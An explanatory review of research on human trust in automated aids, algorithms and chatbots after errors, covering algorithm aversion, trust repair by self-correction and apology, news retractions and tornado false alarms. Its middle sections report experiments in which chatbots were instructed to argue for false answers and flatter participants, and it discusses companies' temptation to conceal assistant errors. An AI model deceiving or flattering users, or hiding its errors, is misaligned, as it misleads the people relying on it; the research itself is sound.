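### When the source might have changed

Asking people for a probability avoids the problem with the slider. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed three experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one. The aid's reliability changed without warning in most conditions. The students' estimates followed the true reliability with a lag and did not fully catch up. The latest result also had a large effect on their estimates.

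That last finding is a problem for the Beta model, which gives a success from an hour ago the same weight as one from a minute ago. Strickland and colleagues compared an equal-weight version with several other models in 240 students. Among the students whose answers clearly favoured one model, the equal-weight version came out best for between 0% and 9%, depending on the condition. A rule that gives more weight to recent results did better:

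new estimate = old estimate + a × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *a* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The version that fitted best overall runs this rule at two speeds. It normally uses the slow estimate and switches to the fast one when the two are far apart, a sign that the aid may have changed. No single model fitted every student, and between 7% and 47% of the students with a clear result seemed not to learn from experience at all.

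The simple rule gives the same asymmetry as the Beta model. A success raises the estimate by a × (1 − t) and a failure lowers it by a × t, so the ratio of fall to rise is t / (1 − t). The rule has no separate weight for bad news, and with a steady source its estimates average out at the true reliability. Unlike the Beta model's estimates, they never settle, because each new result counts as much as the last one did. So the argument that an unbiased learner loses trust faster than they gain it doesn't require people to keep a perfect tally.

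Giving more weight to recent results is reasonable if the source can change. An assistant that gave correct road information all spring may be relying on outdated pages during a fire, and its first error then may be better evidence of its current accuracy than its previous fifty correct answers. A sudden drop in trust could then be the right response. Giving more weight to recent results should also help trust recover when the assistant improves.

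In the ship experiments, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, found that students' estimates of the aid's reliability did not fully recover after a period of low reliability, even once the aid became reliable again. In one condition, the aid was right 90% of the time for 40 ships, 30% for the next 40 and 90% for the last 80. Someone who weighted all 160 results equally would finish with an estimate of 75%, well below the aid's current 90%, without having any bias against errors. Their mistake would be to assume that the aid had never changed. A low estimate after a period of low reliability can therefore come from giving too much weight to errors or to old evidence. If the cause is old evidence, telling people exactly when and how the aid improved might help.

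## Do people lose trust in algorithms and chatbots that err, and can it be repaired?

Losing trust in a source does the most harm when people switch to a worse one. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments in which many people chose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecast better. They called this behavior algorithm aversion.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates, from 0 to 100. A statistical model made the same predictions. One group first made 15 practice predictions and saw how they turned out, a second saw the model's results, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would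 set their bonus for the next ten applicants. Each prediction within five points of the actual rank earned a dollar.

The model was more accurate than the participants but still made large errors, missing by 22 points on average while they missed by 27. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it predict more accurately than they did. This cost them money, since the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own earned $1.38.

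The result held when the human alternative was another participant, and when the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. The effect wasn't always large. In the biggest experiment, with 1,036 people, most participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

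### Were people harder on the model than on themselves?

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Confidence ratings from the business school experiment support this. People who hadn't seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own predictions was 2.7 with no practice and 2.5 after seeing only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

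On another measure from the airline experiment, however, people did learn from their own errors when they had to forecast a number. Before seeing any results, they expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place 17 themselves. The true figures were 6 and about 2. People who saw the model's results halved their forecast for it to 15, and people who saw their own results cut their forecast for themselves by about half, to 8. People's initial forecasts for the model were also far too high, so some loss of confidence in it was justified.

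People who hadn't seen the model's results were more confident in it than in the human, while those who had seen them were about equally confident in both. Most people who were equally confident chose the human, so a modest loss of confidence in the model seems to have been enough to change which one people chose.

### One choice or many

People who use an algorithm every day don't seem to judge its mistakes more harshly than their own. Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, analysed 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions in which patients could use an algorithm or their own judgement. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake and more after they made one themselves. The second change was larger, which is the opposite of what algorithm aversion would predict.

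Lin then ran a laboratory experiment that produced both patterns. Feedback shifted people towards humans when they made a single choice, as in Dietvorst's experiments, and towards algorithms when they chose repeatedly. One likely reason is that a repeated choice is easy to reverse, so a person can drop the algorithm for one dose and return to it for the next. Patients also continually see their own dosing errors. They may also have been unusually well disposed to algorithms if they had chosen to have one.

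The insulin study compares reactions to the algorithm's errors with reactions to the patient's. It doesn't compare errors with successes, so trust asymmetry could still hold among the same patients. But it casts doubt on the idea that seeing an algorithm fail is enough to drive people away for good. A resident who asks an assistant one question on the way to the car is closer to the one-off case, whereas someone who has asked it about traffic every morning for a year is more like the insulin patients.

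### Mistakes that anyone can see

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, report four experiments on blatant mistakes, meaning mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. People relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make one. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, both for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in a reasoning task. In a direct replication of an influential earlier study, blatant mistakes seemed to explain some of the algorithm aversion.

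Avoiding a source after a blatant mistake can be sensible, because a person who gets an easy question wrong will usually get hard ones wrong too. This inference is weaker for chatbots, which can fail at something a child could do and then solve a hard problem. In the first experiment, blatant mistakes had less effect when participants were given more expertise, perhaps because they could also judge the algorithm's other answers.

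Müller-Trede and colleagues found that participants avoided a person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that did. This agrees with the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues, in which trust in AI and human advisers fell and recovered in the same way. In a small master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had people build block structures with guidance from either a robot or a person secretly working for the experimenter. Participants trusted the robot less at first, but a deliberate mistake reduced their trust in the human teammate more than their trust in the robot. These studies therefore give more support to the idea that people avoid whoever makes an obvious mistake than to the idea that they punish machines especially harshly.

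### Chatbots that were always right or always wrong

Unlike the business school's model, a chatbot can argue for its wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much an adviser's bad record reduces its power to persuade. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

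The adviser was usually a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers counted how many people switched to the adviser's side. Some groups learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

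The table shows how many people the chatbot won over in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
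| 3 (same experiment) | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (adults recruited online) | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people got feedback, they followed a chatbot with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

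The 67% reflects over-reliance, because in the third experiment's fifth conversation the chatbot was always wrong and the participant had been right, so everyone who followed it gave up a correct answer. But following it wasn't foolish. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and feedback had just confirmed that the chatbot was right four times out of four. That record made the chatbot seem more reliable than their own judgment, so its one wrong answer was harder to resist.

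The 61% who switched to the chatbot's answer in the first experiment are harder to excuse, because they had seen it proved wrong four times in a row. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can pick the other answer. Participants had little idea of the answer to the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, which is clearly fewer than the 61% who did.

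The chatbots' arguments seem to be part of the reason. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. On average, 17% followed the hint, while 42% followed a chatbot that argued for its answer. Even when feedback had shown the source to be wrong every time, 21% followed the chatbot and 6% followed the hint. Chatbots that flattered the participant in their opening message also persuaded more people, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

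### Suspecting an error and knowing about it

People without feedback still had some sense of when the advice was bad. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the chatbot had any record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. At the end of the second experiment, participants also gave the chatbot that was never right a higher rating for how often it was wrong (4.0 on a scale of 1 to 7) than the one that was always right (3.0). But they had followed both equally in the fifth conversation.

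Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This fits the experiments on blatant mistakes. People seem to trust a source less once they are certain it made a mistake, either because the mistake is obvious or because somebody with authority has told them. If they only suspect a mistake, they may reject that answer but still accept the next bad one.

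Participants were also poor at working out why a chatbot had been wrong. The chatbot that was never right had been instructed to mislead them, but participants who used it and received feedback thought honest error was about as likely an explanation.

### Machines have further to fall

The fourth experiment, in which all participants received feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. Being right in only half of the earlier conversations, instead of all of them, reduced the chatbot's success rate in the fifth from 90% to 55%. The human advisers' rate fell only from 51% to 45%, which could be chance.

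People still followed the half-right chatbot at least as often as the human who had always been right, so they were not avoiding the machine, even though the previous result looks like algorithm aversion on its own. The humans also argued less convincingly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's, and in 35% of the conversations where they defended the correct answer, they made false claims, such as that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. A good record may not make people much more likely to follow an adviser whose explanations sound wrong.

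Reliance on chatbots was high from the start. In their first conversation, 83% of the people who disagreed with the chatbot adopted its answer. After four correct answers, 90% did, which is not clearly higher. A comparison that better matches true and false claims gives a rise from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in chatbots and lose it, rather than building it up through experience. An equal-weight learner who started with high trust would behave in much the same way.

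These results come from five short conversations in one sitting, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. People facing a real fire might try harder to check what they are told. The chatbots were also instructed to deceive, and an assistant that is wrong by accident might argue less well or admit to doubts. On the other hand, the experimenters gave immediate and indisputable feedback, which is better than most users get.

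### What hidden errors do to trust

Trust can collapse only after errors that people know about. If most errors stay hidden, the likelier problem is too much trust. Suppose an assistant is right with probability r, and a user notices a share d of its errors and takes the rest for right answers. To that user, the assistant appears to be right with probability:

apparent reliability = 1 − d × (1 − r)

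Guo and Yang's trust model predicts the level at which the user's trust settles, given this apparent reliability. The table shows the results for an assistant that is right 80% of the time.

| Share of errors noticed | Apparent reliability | Long-run trust if errors and successes count equally | Long-run trust if each error counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Half | 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
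| A quarter | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A tenth | 98% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A user who notices half the errors and counts each one double ends up with an estimate of 0.82, close to the truth. Outside the laboratory, giving errors extra weight may partly make up for the ones people never discover, though it can't make up for much when nearly all errors stay hidden. In an experiment that reveals every result, the same extra weight looks like a bias.

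The errors people notice are also unrepresentative of the errors an assistant makes. Residents rarely find out when an assistant wrongly reports that a road is closed, so they will tend to trust its closure reports too much. Developers who work mainly from complaints would fix the blatant errors first, and users would then have less reason to doubt the wrong answers that remained.

### One bad error at the end

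Even among errors that people notice, some reduce trust more than others. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. Participants imagined that they were either looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful posts on social media. Most saw the AI make one mistake, always a false alarm, which was either mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point. A comparison group saw no mistake. Everyone rated their trust once, at the end, from 1 to 5.

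Average trust was 3.03 in the groups that saw a severe mistake and 3.27 in those that saw a mild one. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. As one participant put it, the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The AI was right about 13 of 14 images in every group that saw a mistake, so overall accuracy can't explain these differences.

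The low rating after a late, severe mistake suggests that people gave more weight to recent results, as did the students who judged the ship-classifying aid. But the evidence that timing and severity work together is fragile. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistake, timing and severity still had separate effects, but their combined effect was no longer statistically significant.

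Freel and colleagues have even weaker evidence for their inference that people are less forgiving when the stakes are higher. In the military setting, trust was significantly lower, by 0.85 points, after a late, severe mistake than after no mistake. In the social media setting, it was 0.55 points lower, which was not significant. The inference may be true, but finding a significant gap in only one setting doesn't establish that the two settings differ, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of setting.

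The experiment also can't show how long the damage lasts, because participants gave only one rating, at the end. Some participants whose AI failed on the first image wrote that they changed their minds as it got the rest right. Freel and colleagues worry that a company could exploit this by arranging for an AI's outputs to end on a success.

### Who should correct a chatbot's mistake?

A source can also try to win back trust, which researchers call trust repair. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of participants received a correction from Drew itself, a third from a web page, and the rest from an "expert" chatbot called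 Dr. Kerry.

All three corrections reduced the false belief by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But participants trusted Drew more when it corrected itself, rating its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.76 when the web page made the correction and 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did. Ratings of its expertise followed the same pattern. One person who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie.

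Sen and Lee call self-correction a form of trust repair, but they measured credibility only at the end. In the group that saw Drew correct itself, its ratings may have fallen after the mistake and then recovered, or they may never have fallen. The experiment also had no group in which the mistake went uncorrected. It supports only the narrower claim that a chatbot is rated more highly if it corrects itself than if somebody else corrects it.

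This reaction is reasonable. A self-correction at least suggests that the chatbot can find its own mistakes, whereas a correction from outside shows only that it was wrong.

People also trust human experts less when an AI corrects the experts' errors. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned university courses with a human adviser, who in some groups overlooked an invalid choice. Trust in the adviser fell even though every participant ended up with a valid timetable, and the AI that caught the error gained no trust. In a follow-up (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 166 people watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for blood clots. Errors again lowered trust in the expert, while trust in the AI that caught them barely changed. An AI that checks people's work may therefore prevent a good deal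 of harm without gaining much trust.

### What an apology restores

People do respond to apologies from robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two building tasks. The robot fetched foam bricks in one task and counted how many were left in a store in the other. In each task it succeeded once and then failed by design. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

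| Task | Trust after success (0–100) | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

No group saw the failure without the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway, because a little time had passed or because people were answering the same questions again. The detailed ratings suggest that the apology had some effect, though not mainly on the robot's perceived competence. After the first apology, ratings of its warmth and communication rose above their starting levels, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is roughly how a careful person should respond, because an apology is evidence of good manners but very little evidence of the robot's ability to count bricks.

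In Guo's thesis, trust in the robot returned to its starting level after an apology, an explanation and a promise. That level was lower than the human teammate's, so there was less trust to regain. The robot still trailed the human by more in people's willingness to rely on it than in their other ratings, so it may be easier to restore people's good opinion of a machine than to get them to depend on it again.

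### Repair that a machine hasn't earned

Trust repair is desirable only if the system deserves the trust. In Naderi and colleagues' study, a robot asked for a second chance and then failed again in the next task, as scripted. Students who believed its apology judged its reliability less accurately than those who didn't. In Sen and Lee's study, one participant took Drew's correction as a sign that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." Drew hadn't learned or updated anything, because the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction.

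A better repair would give people a reason to expect fewer errors. Sen and Lee cite earlier research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures, but demonstrating that the system had improved raised trust above its original level. An assistant that gave a stale answer about Canyon Road could tell the resident that it now receives live closures, if that is true. If it isn't, the assistant should say honestly that the road is closed, that its earlier answer relied on an old page and that the same thing could happen again. This might well lower the resident's trust, which is appropriate because the cause of the error hasn't been fixed.

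A correction is worth making whatever its effect on trust, because it can stop someone from driving into a fire. It also gives users the feedback that Jones's participants needed to tell a good adviser from a bad one. But if a user never noticed the error, the company behind the assistant may be tempted to stay silent, because admitting it could reduce trust. News outlets face the same temptation when they consider retracting a story. Sen and Lee's experiment can't show how much trust such an admission would lose, since every participant learned of the mistake.

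## What happens to trust when news outlets retract stories and disaster warnings prove false?

To measure how much admitting an error reduces trust, researchers have to compare people who hear the admission with people who never learn of the error. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, made this comparison for a news story. They showed 2,862 people in the United States a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State group. The CBC had run a real story based on this man's claims and later retracted it. Participants then saw a second feed that contained, depending on their group, a CBC tweet retracting the story, a critic's tweet questioning it, both or neither.

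Participants rated the claim's accuracy and their trust in the CBC's reporting on four-point scales, both before and after the second feed. The table shows each version's effect compared with seeing neither tweet.

| Second feed | Effect on accuracy of belief | Effect on trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic's doubts | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction first, then critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
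| Critic first, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction changed beliefs far more than it changed trust. Only 19% of people who saw just the retraction still thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the critic's tweet and 63% of those who saw neither. Measured in standard deviations, which make the two scales comparable, the retraction lowered belief by 0.91 and trust by 0.12. The drop in trust was equivalent to one reader in nine moving down one step on the scale while everyone else stayed the same.

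The critic's tweet was also vaguer than the retraction. The critic asked why news organisations had published such an unreliable source, while the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short. The experiment therefore can't show whether people believe an outlet more readily than a critic, or learn more from a plain admission than from a question.

### Does it pay to keep quiet?

Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, argues in News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) that an outlet that leaves the correction to somebody else loses about as much trust as one that corrects itself, and informs readers less: "you're going to take the hit anyway." The claim about informing readers is well supported, but the claim about trust is more doubtful. An outlet that stayed silent lost 0.06 points of trust if a critic spoke up and nothing if nobody did, while an outlet that retracted lost between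 0.11 and 0.17. Even when a critic had spoken first, a retraction lowered trust by a further 0.08 points.

On these figures, an outlet that cared only about its trust ratings would keep quiet about its errors. A better reason to retract a story is to stop readers from believing something false. Trust might also fall much further if readers later learned that the outlet had hidden the error, but Freitag and colleagues didn't test that. They tested one story from an outlet that few Americans know well, and measured trust only in the short term.

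Trust in the CBC fell most among people who generally trusted the media most. The same pattern would appear in a learner who gave successes and errors equal weight. The experiment had no group that read a story and then saw it confirmed, so it can't show whether the retraction lowered trust more than a confirmation would have raised it.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a correction lowers trust at all. In the two experiments in *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it*, people heard news reports, some of which included a correction from the same source. The corrections made people rely less on the false claim but didn't change their trust in the source. This needn't contradict the CBC result. A simple comparison between two groups needs about 1,100 people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.12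 standard deviations, so a smaller experiment could easily miss it.

*Explain Yourself* (De Vos, Iordanou and Chinn, 2026), a study of 178 readers of science and technology news, did find that corrections lowered readers' opinion of the author's expertise. Perceived expertise is narrower than general trust, and an error is direct evidence about expertise, whereas admitting it may count in favour of the author's honesty. Some readers also saw an explanation of why corrections are valuable, which raised trust in the article and its author and offset some of the damage that corrections did to trust in journalism. Each of the four groups had only about 45 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

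### Correcting other people's claims

Journalists also face suspicion when they correct someone else. Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn describe two studies in Nieman Lab's *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (2024), in which people read a journalist's report that a claim was true or false. In the first, which used real fact-checks of political and economic claims, about 10% of readers strongly distrusted a journalist who confirmed a claim, compared with about 22% for one who debunked it. The second found the same tendency with marketing claims, such as whether a cooking trick saved time.

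This finding is about fact-checks, not about outlets that admit their own mistakes. Stein explained the distinction to Dolan (2024), in *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation*, because the researchers use the word "correction" for any article that shows a claim to be false. The journalists in these studies had made no error, so their lower ratings don't show that errors reduce trust.

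Some of the suspicion looks reasonable, because participants found all the claims fairly plausible. A debunking was therefore more surprising than a confirmation, and people said they needed more evidence to believe it. But people were also more suspicious of a debunking when they had already suspected that the claim was false. They were more inclined to think that the journalist was exploiting the situation, for example to push an agenda. Both liberals and conservatives reacted this way, though conservatives were more distrustful overall.

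### The cry-wolf hypothesis

Forecasters worry that people who have lived through many false alarms become less likely to act on the next warning. This is called the cry-wolf hypothesis, after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody comes when a real one appears. The hypothesis is about reliance on warnings, though a loss of trust is the obvious explanation for it.

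Most of the research is about tornadoes in the United States, where false alarms are very common. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. It then calculates:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms. If people reacted to these false alarms as they react to errors in a laboratory memory test, few would still take shelter.

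Some people seem to take warnings less seriously after repeated false alarms. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But people draw such conclusions after a disaster, when they are looking for a reason so many died. Three larger studies compared places with different false alarm ratios and reached conflicting results.

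*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (a fairly typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most serious evidence for the hypothesis because it measures deaths and injuries, but the study had no data on what people did when they heard the warnings.

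For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Their results imply that in a county with a ratio ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were 39% lower.

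These estimates are less certain than one might expect from 804 interviews. Everyone interviewed about an event lived in the same county and had the same ratio, so the study compares 17 places. Only 11% of sampled households took part. Trainor and colleagues urge caution and call for other researchers to check the result.

In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim and colleagues found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. They concluded that worries about false alarms making the public complacent may be overblown.

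### Why the studies disagree

People don't know how many false alarms they have had. Trainor and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were locally on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), and 65% of people answered 1 or 2, even though more than half of the warnings in most of the areas had been false. The actual proportion of false alarms did not predict people's answers once the researchers accounted for other factors. Lim and colleagues also found no link between actual and perceived false alarm rates.

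People's estimates of how common false alarms are may reflect their trust in the forecaster as much as their experience. In Trainor's survey, people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer. Respondents' estimates didn't predict what they did, and in Lim's survey, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

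People understandably misjudge the false alarm ratio, because a correct warning looks much like a false one from most houses. When a tornado does occur, it crosses less than 1% of the warned area, according to The Weather Network's *Why people ignore severe weather warnings (or do they?)*. If only a quarter of warnings are correct, a tornado hits a given house in the area less than once in 400 warnings. Cutting the false alarm ratio from 75% to 50% would raise that limit to once in 200, a change no household could notice from its own experience.

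Whether a warning seems false depends on how people think about near misses, dangers that came close but did no harm. A family whose neighbours lost a roof might feel that the warning was right, or that they spent an hour in the basement for nothing. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them said forecasters lied. Another 2% thought there was no such thing as a false alarm.

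Specialists also differ in the terms they use. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from researchers at University College London, uses "near miss" for a dangerous event that came without a warning but did no harm. It also advises agencies to explain why a false alarm happened, because people who understand why usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. That would fit the difference between the 41% and the 35%.

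The studies also measured different responses. People can tell a survey that they would take shelter but not do it, or want to take shelter and have nowhere to go. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017 and killed 16 people. The survivors described following the threat closely and reacting as it changed, even though the National Weather Service had issued more than 25 tornado warnings for southern Georgia that day, which might have made people complacent. Many felt they had no safe place to go, and the two manufactured-home parks where most of the victims died had no storm shelters.

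Interviews with only 23 survivors are limited evidence, and they can't show what the people who died were thinking. But the interviews show why a death in an area with many false alarms doesn't prove that someone ignored a warning. Such areas may also differ from others in housing, storms or residents' incomes, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

False alarms might also make people respond more slowly without making them ignore warnings. In Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren had gone off falsely several times, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. That delay could be fatal, but a survey that recorded only whether people took shelter would miss it if she eventually did.

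### Experiments with false alarms

An experiment avoids the problem of differences between places by randomly assigning people to false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) analyzed decisions by 354 students, who each chose whether to salt a town's roads on 60 simulated winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and not salting on a night that froze cost $5,000. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, since a 20% chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $1,000.

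Most students also received advice from a computer aid. The researchers varied the chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting. A more cautious aid raised more false alarms but missed fewer of the 18 nights that froze.

| Aid advises salting if chance of freezing is at least | False alarms | Freezes missed | Average trust (1–6) | Average cost per night if students always followed the aid | Average cost of students' actual decisions |
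|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | $963 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | $920 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | $963 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | $1,138 | $1,020 |

(The costs come from the chance of freezing each night, so they don't depend on luck.)

Students with the most cautious aid showed a cry-wolf effect. They trusted their aid least and made the worst decisions. It advised salting on 56 of the 60 nights, and they often ignored it, although following it every time would have saved them about $90 a night.

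At the other extreme, students trusted the 40% aid as much as any other but agreed with it no more often than they would have by chance. They were right not to follow it, because its many misses made it less reliable than their own judgment. Someone looking only at the trust ratings would have thought this aid was the best of the four.

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but made no detectable difference to trust, decisions or how closely students followed the advice. Telling students the chance of freezing as well as the advice reduced the average cost from $1,052 to $1,002 a night across all four aids, raised trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and made students more likely to follow the advice. One likely reason is that a night above freezing seems to contradict plain advice to salt, but not a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing.

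The effect of false alarms was also small in an online experiment in the UK. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) asked people how many of 500 points they would spend to protect themselves against an extreme season. Everyone saw the forecast probability, and a warning whenever it was 60% or more. For nine seasons, one group had accurate forecasts, one had false alarms in nearly half the seasons and one had missed alarms in nearly half. In the tenth season, all three groups had accurate forecasts.

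People who had experienced many false alarms offered less for protection after a warning, but no less when there was no warning, so they seem to have discounted the warnings without deciding that the whole system was useless. But the stated probability affected their offers much more than the history of false alarms did. Tornado studies may struggle to find a cry-wolf effect partly because the effect is real but modest, and differences between places easily hide it.

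### The cost of missing an event

Unless their forecasts improve, forecasters who issue fewer tornado warnings will raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor reports that this happened when forecasters adopted a higher threshold for warnings, and that people also had less time to take cover.

Raising the warning threshold saves lives only if the cry-wolf effect is strong enough. Without that effect, the extra misses lead to more deaths, and having fewer false alarms only spares people inconvenience. If Simmons and Sutter are right, fewer false alarms also save lives, because more people act on the remaining warnings. They estimated that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the National Weather Service could not have reduced casualties just by raising or lowering its threshold.

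Misses also affect later behaviour, though not always in the same way. In the UK experiment, people who had experienced many missed alarms paid more for protection, with or without a warning. After a warning, they also took less account of how likely the extreme season was. By contrast, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a tornado survey in which people who thought forecasters missed more events trusted warnings less and were less willing to follow them. After a miss, people may conclude that the forecaster is unreliable or that the danger is greater than they thought, and these conclusions can lead to opposite behaviour.

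### What carries over to a chatbot

The retraction experiment supports correcting a wrong answer plainly and agrees with the finding that people rate a chatbot more highly when it corrects itself than when someone else does. A news outlet can post a retraction where many of the original readers will see it, but a resident who asked an assistant about Canyon Road at three o'clock may have closed the conversation and be driving by ten past. A correction helps them only if the assistant can send an alert. Critics are also less likely to find errors made in private conversations, so the company behind a chatbot has even more reason than a newspaper to keep quiet about them.

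The research on debunking matters when a question contains a rumour. If a resident asks how long the drive will take "now that Canyon Road has reopened", and the road is still closed, the assistant has to contradict them before it can help. If people react to chatbots as they do to journalists, they will be more suspicious of this answer than of an equally accurate one that confirms what they heard. The assistant could at least supply the extra evidence that people say they want by naming the county's road page and the time it was last updated. But Stein and Meyersohn studied only journalists, and people may be less likely to suspect a chatbot of having an agenda.

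The tornado findings are harder to apply to assistants. A siren interrupts people who may not have been thinking about the weather, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a road is already concerned. Everyone in town can also see that no tornado came after a false siren, but an assistant's false alarms about roads tend to stay hidden, so they may reduce trust in it less.

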